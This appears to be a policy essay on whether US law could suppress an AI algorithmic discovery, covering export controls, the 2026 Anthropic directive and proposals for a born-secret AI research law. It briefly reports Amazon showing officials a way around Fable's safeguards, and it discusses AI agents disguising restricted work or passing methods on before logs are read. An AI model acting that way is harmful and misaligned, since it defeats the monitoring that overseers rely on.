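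The study concludes that the Act made these technologies less visible, as intended. That is true for American inventors, but the study left out foreign citations, so it provides little evidence about foreign rivals. The loss of later American inventions is a harm whether or not a foreign government learned the secret.

A Defense Science Board task force had reached a similar view about research in general. It credited the 1946 release of wartime work with increasing America's lead in microwave electronics and computers, and doubted that transistors would have developed so well in secret. It recommended keeping research mostly open and protecting detailed designs and manufacturing techniques. The task force thought the Pentagon could profitably cut the amount of secret technical information by perhaps 90 percent by making less of it secret and keeping it secret for less time.

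### What is a delay worth?

Secrecy can be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. The best example is the graphite measurement that American physicists withheld in 1940. German scientists might have found their own mistake about graphite in a few more years, but the war would have been over by then.

A delay is most useful when people have a plan for the extra time. The centrifuge agreement lasted about fifteen years before Khan's theft, and in that time governments negotiated the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave many countries a reason not to build weapons. A faster spread of centrifuges could have made the treaty harder to agree on, though secrecy didn't produce it. The Defense Science Board valued secrecy mainly for lead time, and warned that a lead disappears unless another advance follows it.

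Even someone who cares only about staying ahead has reason to care how much secrecy slows American research. If secrecy delays a rival by two years and American researchers by one, the lead grows by one year. If it delays the Americans more than the rival, the lead shrinks.

Secrecy's successes are also harder to see than its failures. The Fuchs and Khan cases are well known, but an idea that no rival found would leave little public trace. Gross mentions two wartime patent applications for cryptography that stayed secret until 2000. Thousands of patent secrecy orders are still in force, and some may be protecting inventions that no other country has. But some failures are hidden too, because a government that steals a secret or discovers it independently has good reason to keep quiet.

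### Ideas that need no rare material

The small number of nuclear powers is a poor guide to how well secrecy would protect a mathematical method or software. Someone who learns a weapon design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium to build it, but a code-breaking method may require only a computer. Without a material barrier, secrecy has to provide nearly all the protection. Theft is also more valuable, because the thief can use the method without anything like Khan's purchasing network.

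The evidence on independent discovery applies more directly. The Nth Country physicists worked mostly with publications and calculations, as a mathematician or programmer would. Public-key encryption lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. British government mathematicians developed it in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997, but American academics published the same basic idea in 1976. Anthropic and OpenAI also found cryptographic weaknesses separately in 2026, although companies with similar tools are more likely to make similar discoveries.

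Tacit knowledge could still slow a rival down, because a method that depends on hundreds of engineering choices is harder to reproduce from a description than a short algorithm. Some AI research also has a partial equivalent of scarce material, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips. A rival without enough chips might gain little from a stolen training method. But a method that achieves the same capability with less computing power would weaken that barrier.

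The harm that Gross and de Rassenfosse and colleagues measured did not depend on rare material, since most of the patents they studied had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Researchers in any field lose something when they cannot read about a colleague's advance. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to AI, however. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so an order on one of those methods might take little away from outside researchers, while an order on a result that its author would otherwise have published would take away much more.

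## Could existing law reach a discovery about AI algorithms?

The United States has tried to slow its rivals in AI mainly by controlling exports of the advanced chips used to train leading models. An algorithmic discovery could make these controls less effective by letting a rival reach the same capability with fewer chips.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. The comparison understates the problem in one respect. Better bomb physics can save a few kilograms of plutonium, but nobody can build a bomb with a thousandth of the usual amount, and no one has found a similar physical minimum for the chips AI needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, lists protecting algorithmic secrets as a separate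 problem from protecting model weights. It also warns that the need for many thousands of chips "could change".

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated the rate of this change in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by fitting a statistical model to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. A thousandfold reduction takes just under seven years at the central rate, and about four years or nearly twelve at the ends of the range.

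Gundlach and colleagues re-examined that estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They attributed most of the gain they could explain to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Its savings in computing power grow with the size of the training run. If a few ideas produce most of the progress, secrecy looks more attractive because officials would have fewer ideas to protect. But an idea whose benefits grow with scale may look ordinary in a small experiment, so its author and officials might both fail to recognise its importance in time.

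### One researcher, one method

Suppose an American researcher finds a learning method that trains a general AI system with a thousandth of the usual computing power. A company that needed 100,000 chips for a training run would need 100. She worked alone, using her own savings and a few rented chips. She has no employer, no security clearance, and no government grant or contract. She can explain the method in a ten-page paper.

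She also has code that implements the method and the weights of a model she trained with it. The law may treat these differently from the idea in the paper, and most of the government's recent efforts have concerned finished models. The question here is whether any existing legal power could stop her from sharing the idea.

### Nuclear secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act almost certainly does not cover her method, because a general learning method, like algebra, can be applied to nuclear weapons and materials but is not specifically about them. Officials also could not add chips to the Act's list of special nuclear materials, because anything they add must be capable of releasing atomic energy.

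The Atomic Energy Act could apply to what a researcher does with a new AI algorithm. If she used it to train a model to design nuclear weapon components or improve uranium enrichment, her results could be Restricted Data. A general model's answers about nuclear weapons could be too. She could avoid this by keeping her experiments away from nuclear subjects.

The Atomic Energy Act's duty to report useful inventions poses a slightly greater risk if read literally, since a cheap, capable AI system would be useful in running a reactor. But that reading would also cover better pumps and stronger steel, and would require much of American industry to report to the Energy Department.

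### Patent secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act could cover her method if she applied for a patent and a defence agency asked for secrecy. An agency worried about foreign military AI would probably consider a thousandfold reduction in computing power reason enough to ask, and the screeners' category list already includes the heading "Computers".

She might not be able to get a patent. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because it runs on an ordinary computer. A federal appeals court applied that rule to AI in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), rejecting patents that applied generic machine learning to television schedules but leaving room for inventions that improve machine learning itself. Later that year, a Patent Office panel led by Squires, the office's director, accepted a method of training a model on new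 tasks without losing what it had already learned (*Ex parte Desjardins*). Her method would have a reasonable chance if she claimed a specific training procedure rather than a formula.

The same appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be human, which could be a greater obstacle. If her AI assistant proposed the method and she only recognised its value, there may be no human inventor. Neither problem would prevent a secrecy order, since an agency can ask for one before examiners decide whether an invention is patentable, but both give her less reason to apply for a patent. As AI systems make more of the discoveries, fewer discoveries may reach the Patent Office.

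AI developers often have little reason to file for a patent anyway. A training method leaves few traces in the finished model, so a patent owner would struggle to prove that a competitor had used it, and every competitor could learn the method from the published patent.

Developers that do file may publish before the government can react. Google filed its first patent application on the transformer in May 2017, and its researchers posted the paper online about three weeks later. The Damnjanovics, the couple who invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, did not receive their secrecy order for almost eighteen months. An agency would have to act far faster to stop an AI researcher who files and publishes in the same month. The researcher could also publish first and apply for a patent within the year that American law allows.

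### Classification, contracts and clearances

Executive classification does not cover the method, because the government does not own, produce or control it. That could change if she took public money. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of government-funded basic research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, but classification is the proper control where national security requires one. Defence contracts often go further and forbid contractors to release even unclassified information about the work without approval, though fundamental research is exempt.

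A researcher with a security clearance could also have to submit her writing for prepublication review. After reading secret assessments of AI research, she might find it hard to prove that an idea was her own.

A researcher who uses private money and signs nothing escapes all of this. But an employee of an AI company has usually signed a contract that gives the company ownership of her inventions and forbids her to disclose them. Government officials could then keep her method unpublished by persuading the company, without giving her an order. The cryptography research pauses reported in 2026 happened this way.

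In 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, responded to a Biden administration memorandum on AI and national security with the fear that the government would argue that companies must keep their algorithms secret "under penalty of law". That fear is realistic for algorithms that a company develops under a classified contract. It is much less realistic for this researcher, because the existing penalties depend on a step she has not taken, such as filing for a patent or accepting a clearance.

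### Export controls on an idea

Export control comes closest to covering the method itself. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations apply to "technology" as well as goods and software. The underlying statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, defines technology as information "in tangible or intangible form" that is necessary to develop, produce or use something, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A method of training AI models fits this definition fairly well because it is information for developing software.

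Fitting the definition does not mean that she needs a licence. Most technology that is not on the department's control list can go to most countries without one, although embargoed countries are an exception. To restrict her method, the department would have to act in one of these ways:

- It could add the method to the control list, normally after notice to the public.
- It could use a holding category for newly identified technologies, called 0Y521. In January 2020 the department used this category for software that trains neural networks to analyse aerial and satellite images.
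- It could send her an "is informed" letter, which tells one person or company that it needs a licence from now on.

The letter is the fastest option. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department does not normally publish them, and an exporter may have no warning before one arrives.

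After receiving a letter, she would need to be careful about conversations in her own office. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. If she explained the method at a whiteboard to an Indian engineer on a work visa, she could be exporting it to India. She could explain it freely to an American citizen or a permanent resident, though a born-secret rule would restrict those conversations too.

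However, she can easily avoid the regulations by publishing. They do not cover technology that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share and for which the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. She may send a manuscript to a foreign co-author or journal editor if she intends to make it public. A company that keeps the same method secret can use neither exclusion, so it would need a licence to share the method with its own foreign engineers.

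Because of these exclusions, export controls restrict a method most when its owner is hiding it and stop applying once she makes it public. That made sense when the aim was to prevent foreigners from quietly acquiring American industrial know-how, but it makes export control a poor way to suppress a discovery whose author wants everyone to have it.

The department might argue that a letter sent before publication removes the exclusion, because she would no longer be free to release the method. The regulations do not clearly support this, since the exclusion depends on what she has done with the information and does not require her to get permission first. But a wilful violation can carry up to twenty years in prison, and Congress has exempted the department's decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies in court. A cautious researcher might well delay publication while her lawyer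 tried to find out whether the department was right.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most American sanctions, lets the President restrict economic dealings after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. The power covers transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, so it could apply if our researcher sold her method to a foreign company or developed it with a foreign co-owner. If she dealt only with Americans, the President would struggle to find a transaction to block.

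The Act also exempts "informational materials", including publications. Congress added this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and widened it in 1994. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on it when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the exemption in sanctions practice is for materials that already exist. She could therefore send a foreign reader her finished paper, but might not be able to accept money from a sanctioned company to adapt the method to its computers.

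The emergency law's exemption does not protect exports that certain export control laws already restrict, or acts that the espionage statutes forbid. If the Commerce Department had lawfully controlled the method for some of the purposes covered by those export control laws, the exemption might no longer protect her paper. On its own, however, the emergency power is a weaker basis than export control for restricting a published idea.

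It is somewhat stronger against AI services. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The Review considers another possible basis, a 2019 emergency order on information technology, a bad fit for AI exports because the order was meant to address foreign technology entering the United States.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry towards national defence. Under its best-known power, the government can require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers. The government might use this power to make an AI company train a model for the armed forces, but it does not bar the company's researchers from publishing a method they already have. Secrecy terms in the resulting contract could cover their new work for the government. Most of the Act's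 powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

Another part of the Act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order to make AI developers report their largest training runs, their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. The main threshold for reporting was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

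Even if that order were still in force, it probably wouldn't cover her. She could produce a model comparable to one at the threshold with a thousandth of the computing power, about 10^23 operations, and would not have to report it. A future order could require reports on methods instead of computing power, but the Act's confidentiality rules restrict what the government does with the information and don't stop the person who provided it from talking.

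| Power | Does it cover her method? | What would trigger it | How she stays outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | No | Applying the method to weapons or nuclear materials | Keep the work general |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Only if she seeks a patent | An application, then a defence agency's request | Publish first, or never file |
| Executive classification | No | Government ownership, funding or control | Use private money |
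| Contract or clearance terms | Only if she agrees to them | Signing a contract or accepting a clearance | Sign nothing |
| Export controls | Possibly, after a new listing or letter | Sharing the method abroad or with a foreign person | Publish it, or tell only Americans |
| Emergency economic powers | Barely | A declared emergency and a foreign interest | Avoid foreign deals; send only finished papers |
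| Defense Production Act | Not as a secrecy rule | An order for work or information | It imposes no general duty of silence |

Each legal power that could restrict a researcher who discovers something about AI algorithms depends on a choice she makes, such as filing for a patent, taking a grant or talking privately to a foreign colleague. None clearly prevents her from posting a paper about the discovery online.

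### The 2025 rule on model weights

The government has had more success claiming control over finished models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without knowing how its developer trained it. The rule applied to the unpublished weights of advanced models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but did not restrict training methods in general.

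The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with its main requirements, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown calls the outcome a policy of non-enforcement, while Harvard Law Review says the department rescinded the rule. Either way, the department had given up its most direct control on model weights a year before it wanted to restrict two models quickly.

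A model that our researcher trained using her discovery and 10^23 operations would have fallen far below the rule's threshold, even if it was as capable as the models the rule covered.

### The directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it had launched three days earlier. Mythos 5 was especially good at finding flaws in software, and Fable 5 was a version for general customers with safeguards against such use.

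The letter required a licence for any export of the models. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026), this included sending a model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries and releasing it to a foreign person in America. The rule applied to foreigners of every nationality, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, but did not ban Americans from using the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), however, described the letter as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

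Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence if an item might go to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Before the letter was public, Just Security had expected it to rest on the power over weapons of mass destruction that Commerce had used in its chip letters.

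The government acted after Amazon, according to press reports, showed officials a way to get around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side, saying that the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

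On 26 June Lutnick exempted listed partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, after eighteen days of restrictions, he withdrew the requirement for both models in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

The directive's main legal weakness was that most of Anthropic's customers never received the models. They sent questions over the internet to Anthropic's computers and got answers back. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

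The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review answers that the deemed export rule leaves out the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it. The comparison is fair, though distillation may be much easier than reconstructing a large program.

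Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control: the weights, particular dangerous answers, and all access to the model. The weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. Dangerous answers might count as technology if they helped someone develop an item the rules already cover, such as equipment for a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign access is the hardest to justify, because it would also block harmless uses, such as a student in Canada asking for help with an essay.

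A method does not fit neatly into any of the three, but explaining it to a foreign colleague would be a release of technology in the ordinary sense, so the best argument against the directive would not help our researcher much. Two lawyers quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that export rules, "designed for discrete transfers of static information", are a poor match for systems that generate endless new answers. That objection would be little use to the researcher either, because a ten-page paper on a learning method is the kind of static information the rules were designed for.

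She has a stronger case than Anthropic on publication. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for widely distributed software, but the company had sold access to its models without giving anyone a copy. Once she posts her paper, every reader has the whole method. The department would also struggle to make the method secret again, whereas Anthropic could switch off its models within hours. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) notes that controls have historically worked much worse on intangible goods, such as software and data, than on physical ones.

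No court ruled on the directive while it was in force. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later, which probably left a judge with little reason to decide the question.

### The unpublished review framework

The government has also built a system for examining powerful models before their release. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

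Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework but would not release it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

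*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote for the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. His best evidence is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic. OpenAI had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners whose names it gave to officials. In July the administration approved a wider release. OpenAI was free to refuse the request, and it may have agreed for its own reasons, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models, which would probably make a company reluctant to say no.

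Some models may never reach the public, according to a separate Just Security analysis. The order sets no date by which a covered model must be released beyond trusted partners, so the government and a willing developer could keep it restricted indefinitely. That would be a form of secrecy by agreement, although it would withhold the use of a model rather than an idea.

Our researcher could still attract the government's attention under this framework. The test measures what a model can do, so it could identify a capable model that she had trained with little computing power. But she would have to submit the model first. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. Depending on how officials define these, the exemption could cover the kind of model her method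 makes possible. If she took part, officials would learn what her model could do, but the order does not call for her to explain how she trained it.

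## What would a born-secret law for AI research have to specify?

No existing power clearly allows a government to stop a researcher from posting a new training method online, so it would need a new law. Mark and Scher conclude that only Congress could provide it. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency settles a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think the statute would have to make clear that the agency's policies fell within its authority, but would not have to name particular policies.

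### Who has proposed one

Mark and Scher base their discussion on the Atomic Energy Act. They describe two rules that would work together. One would require developers to get government approval before releasing a powerful model, and the other would classify sensitive AI research, including work outside the government. They offer classification as an example for legal analysis and do not say it should be a priority.

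Their paper leaves unclear how closely the proposed rule would follow the born-secret rule. One passage would give certain agencies the authority to classify different kinds of research, which suggests that a result would be unrestricted until an official acted. Another would have researchers release their findings once the government had declassified them, which suggests that results would be secret from the start.

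The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI, has produced a more detailed text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. These limits would gradually fail if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less computing power, so Article VIII also restricts research. The notes to that article cite both the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents.

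The treaty goes further than either law, since neither forbids the work itself. It would bar anyone from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing "prohibited" research, while "controlled" research could continue under monitoring.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper, lists 28 possible methods for enforcing such a treaty. One is reviewing papers before publication, for which the paper again cites both laws. Aaron Scher of MIRI wrote or co-wrote all three works, so support for using these precedents is narrower than the number of papers suggests.

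Some officials have compared AI to nuclear weapons without proposing nuclear-style secrecy. In a speech on 30 June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe described the capabilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He did not suggest classifying AI research and spent much of the speech explaining how the CIA would adopt commercial technology faster.

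### When would secrecy begin?

Congress could make a method secret when someone creates it, when an official designates it, or when its author wants to publish.

Making AI research secret from the moment of its creation would disrupt an AI company immediately. Engineers share code and test results all day, and each exchange could be an unlawful disclosure unless everyone involved were authorised. Congress would probably have to authorise existing teams in advance, much as the Atomic Energy Commission gave companies permits from 1955.

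If secrecy began with an official decision, the researcher would know what she could not disclose, and everyone else could continue as before. But an official would first have to learn about the method. The law would therefore have to require researchers to report important results, and probably to wait a short time before publishing. The Atomic Energy Act gives inventors 180 days to report, which is too long in a field where researchers often post papers within weeks of finishing them.

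Review before publication would interfere least with research, and Scher suggests that automated classifiers could speed it up. It would suit universities but do little about companies that never publish, because a rival would have to steal their methods or learn them by hiring their staff.

Congress would also have to say what happens in doubtful cases. Under the executive order on classification, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, officials are not to classify information if they have significant doubt about the need. A born-secret rule instead starts by presuming secrecy. The choice would matter a great deal in AI, because researchers may not know for years whether a result is important.

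### Testing a definition

The hardest part of writing the law would be defining which research it covers. A physicist usually knows whether she is working on a nuclear weapon, but a large share of machine learning papers describe a method claimed to make some AI system better or cheaper.

Scher and colleagues try to keep their definition narrow. It covers methods of training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, is exempt if it does not advance general capabilities.

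This definition would probably have missed the transformer in 2017. Google's researchers introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper mainly about translating between languages. They trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight chips. An official reading the paper that June would have seen a specific application, a translation system that worked better and took less computing to train.

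With hindsight, the transformer is the kind of discovery that the drafters want to catch. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduced the necessary computing power by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. But if officials took "dramatically" to mean at least tenfold, they would miss it. Whether the transformer qualified would also depend on the size of the training run officials used to measure the savings. Under a born-secret rule, the 2017 transformer paper might have been secret from the start without anyone realising it until researchers around the world had built on it.

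*Article VIII*, a version of the treaty article on the website of the 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much broader. It covers any improvement in how developers create frontier models that would increase capabilities or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". It also covers AI research outside machine learning. It would probably have covered the transformer if officials had counted the best translation systems of 2017 as frontier models.

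The broad definition would also cover routine work. Suppose an engineer at an AI company changes how a training program moves data between a chip's memory and its processor, and the company's next frontier model costs 5 percent less to train. The broad definition would restrict her change because it makes development more efficient, while the narrow one would not.

But small savings add up. Fourteen successive improvements of 5 percent halve the cost of training, and forty-five cut it to a tenth. If officials judged each change separately, they would miss the combined reduction, and a researcher could avoid the law by publishing a large discovery in pieces. If they judged the changes together, a review article that collected forty-five published techniques could become secret. The government's argument about compilation in the *Progressive* case would then apply to ordinary scientific writing.

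A researcher may also be unable to tell whether her own method meets the definition. Scher notes that many ideas work well in small experiments but poorly in large ones. Only a company or government with thousands of chips could test the method at large scale, so an academic would have to guess or ask one of them for help.

Officials could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a list of restricted methods, but rivals would learn from it which methods work. This is partly why the government keeps its nuclear classification guides and its list of patent categories secret, which leaves outsiders just as unsure about what is restricted.

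Any definition would need frequent revision. The treaty would let a technical body change the categories, but an American agency would normally take much longer to do so. According to Mark and Scher, the White House budget office can spend up to 90 days reviewing a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. These steps alone could take seven or eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer comments. In that time, the computing power needed for a given result would roughly halve at the rate Epoch AI estimated. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure. That would keep the rules more current, but outside researchers could lose their main chance to object before a rule took effect.

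### Guilt and public knowledge

If Congress copied the Atomic Energy Act's test of guilt, the law could cover almost anyone who posted a useful AI paper. Foreign developers would read the paper too, so its author might have reason to believe that it would give a foreign nation an advantage.

Princeton CITP argues that Judge Warren largely inferred the state of mind of *The Progressive*'s editors from the harm their article could do. It suggests that a court might treat an AI developer the same way, especially one that had publicly warned about the dangers of its own models. A law that worked this way would give companies a reason to stop issuing warnings.

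Congress could instead punish only people who knew that a method was restricted. Prosecutors could prove that knowledge with an official letter if secrecy began with a designation, but they would struggle to prove it if secrecy began at creation. The law should also protect people who make a restricted discovery by accident and report it. Under Article IX of the MIRI treaty, each country would set up a secure system for such reports. The article leaves penalties to national law, though a footnote suggests that governments explore treating the deliberate development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

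The law would also have to specify how it treats published information. Representative McCloskey's 1980 bill would have exempted lawfully published nuclear data, and anything derived from it, from secrecy. A similar exemption would defeat the purpose of an AI law, because nearly every new AI method builds on published ones. But if information stayed legally secret after a leak, as Restricted Data does, American engineers might be unable to discuss a method that their foreign competitors were already using. The law could avoid both problems by lifting the restrictions on a method once it became public, while still punishing the person who leaked it. A determined leaker could then end a method's legal secrecy, but the government would have little hope of making the method secret again after a leak.

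### Foreign staff and AI agents

Leading AI companies employ researchers from many countries. If the law required security clearances, a foreign researcher could lose access to her own discovery, and the company would lose the person who understood it best. She would still remember the method, and if she went home because she could no longer work on it, the clearance rule would have helped send the secret abroad.

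Congress could reduce this risk by automatically authorising the discoverer and her existing colleagues in return for a promise not to disclose the method. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying researchers to do other work. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. Other parts of their treaty are less favourable to researchers, such as interviews and monitoring of where they work.

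A born-secret law for AI could easily cover discoveries by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, because the nuclear definition it could follow does not require a human author. Controlling those discoveries would be hard. An agent might find a method overnight and pass it to other agents before anyone read the logs. If the law required knowledge of the discovery, nobody would be guilty, but without that requirement it could punish a company for a discovery that none of its staff had seen.

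The law could require companies to screen their AI agents' work. Scher describes AI systems that would check code and experiment logs and send inspectors only the possible violations. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems in this way raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But users or agents might disguise restricted work, and inspectors could only check computers they knew about. The screening system might also need a description of the forbidden methods, which would make it worth stealing.

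### Review, compensation and expiry

How long secrecy should last depends on its purpose. A restriction meant to preserve a lead over China would lose most of its value once Chinese developers had the method, and six months or a year might be long enough. If Congress instead wanted to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, the restriction would have to last until the danger had passed, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

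Neither existing law is a good model for the first purpose. Restricted Data has no expiry date, and agencies renew nearly all patent secrecy orders. An AI law could make each restriction lapse unless officials gave an independent panel fresh evidence that the method was still dangerous and still unknown to rivals.

Officials may be reluctant to release information if they cannot restrict it again later. Secrecy News' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* reported that the department had to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act before it could return sensitive weapon design information to the Restricted Data category. That information had remained classified in the meantime, so it could still be protected. A published AI method would be almost impossible to recall, whatever the law allowed, so officials would have good reason to release methods in stages,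 perhaps to a few university laboratories first.

Compensation would matter most to people outside the large companies. A company that could keep using its secret method might lose little, and might even gain if competitors could not publish the same idea. A start-up that wanted to sell the method could lose its whole business. It would also struggle to prove the loss, as the Damnjanovics did. An academic might care more about credit. The physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 had a simple way to protect it, by publishing the papers later with their original dates.

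### What delay could buy

Supporters of research restrictions start from the weakness of controls on chips. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today, the treaty's limit, would take only 10^22 in a little over four years. The treaty would not monitor a training run that small. They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, could complete it in about a week. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers or lose control, and Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it is possible.

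The concentration of AI research makes restrictions more practical. The treaty's drafters estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. These companies already keep many methods secret, so a law might deprive outsiders of little. It could also protect a cautious company from losing business to one that published or sold a dangerous method.

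Most researchers and investors would probably obey. Scher informally estimates that a treaty like MIRI's would reduce frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate is for an international ban with criminal penalties, whereas an American secrecy law would leave foreign researchers free to make the same discoveries.

Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Secrecy could preserve the lead for longer than a pause, since American companies would keep working. But secrecy would also slow those companies if their researchers could no longer learn from one another. Similarly, inventors seem to have done less follow-up work when patents on related inventions were secret.

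Whether a delay makes people safer depends on the danger. Secrecy could help if terrorists or a hostile government would otherwise copy a method. It would do much less if a leading company were about to lose control of its own AI, because the company would already have the method and could keep using it. This is why the MIRI treaty bans the research instead of only hiding its results.

### Research without plutonium

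Mark and Scher suggest that the born-secret rule may have succeeded indirectly, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons and there are no widely known cases of private groups having them. But the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium probably did more than secrecy to keep the number low, and AI research has no equally strong barrier. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s would have cost around $250,000 at mid-2025 prices. Scher considers clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

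Training a frontier model with a new method still takes thousands of chips, and governments can watch for that more easily than for the spread of the method itself. But that is a reason to monitor large training runs, which governments can do without keeping the method secret.

Algorithms are also hard to contain because they can be short. Mark and Scher point to Jack Teixeira, an American guardsman who pleaded guilty after classified documents about the war in Ukraine spread through online chat rooms in 2023. He had access to them under an established security system. A ten-page training method that several thousand company employees needed for their work would probably be harder to protect.

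A broad law would affect far more people than the staff of leading companies. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. Many of these researchers work on general methods that could improve a medical system and a frontier model equally well. The law could also restrict safety research, because some techniques can make a model both safer and more capable. For example, training models on human ratings made them better behaved and more useful.

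Secrecy could also hide dangers. If a new method made AI systems harder to understand, independent scientists could not study the problem, and officials would depend heavily on the company that wanted to use it. Scher warns that governments could misuse some ways of enforcing research restrictions for political repression or to suppress legitimate work.

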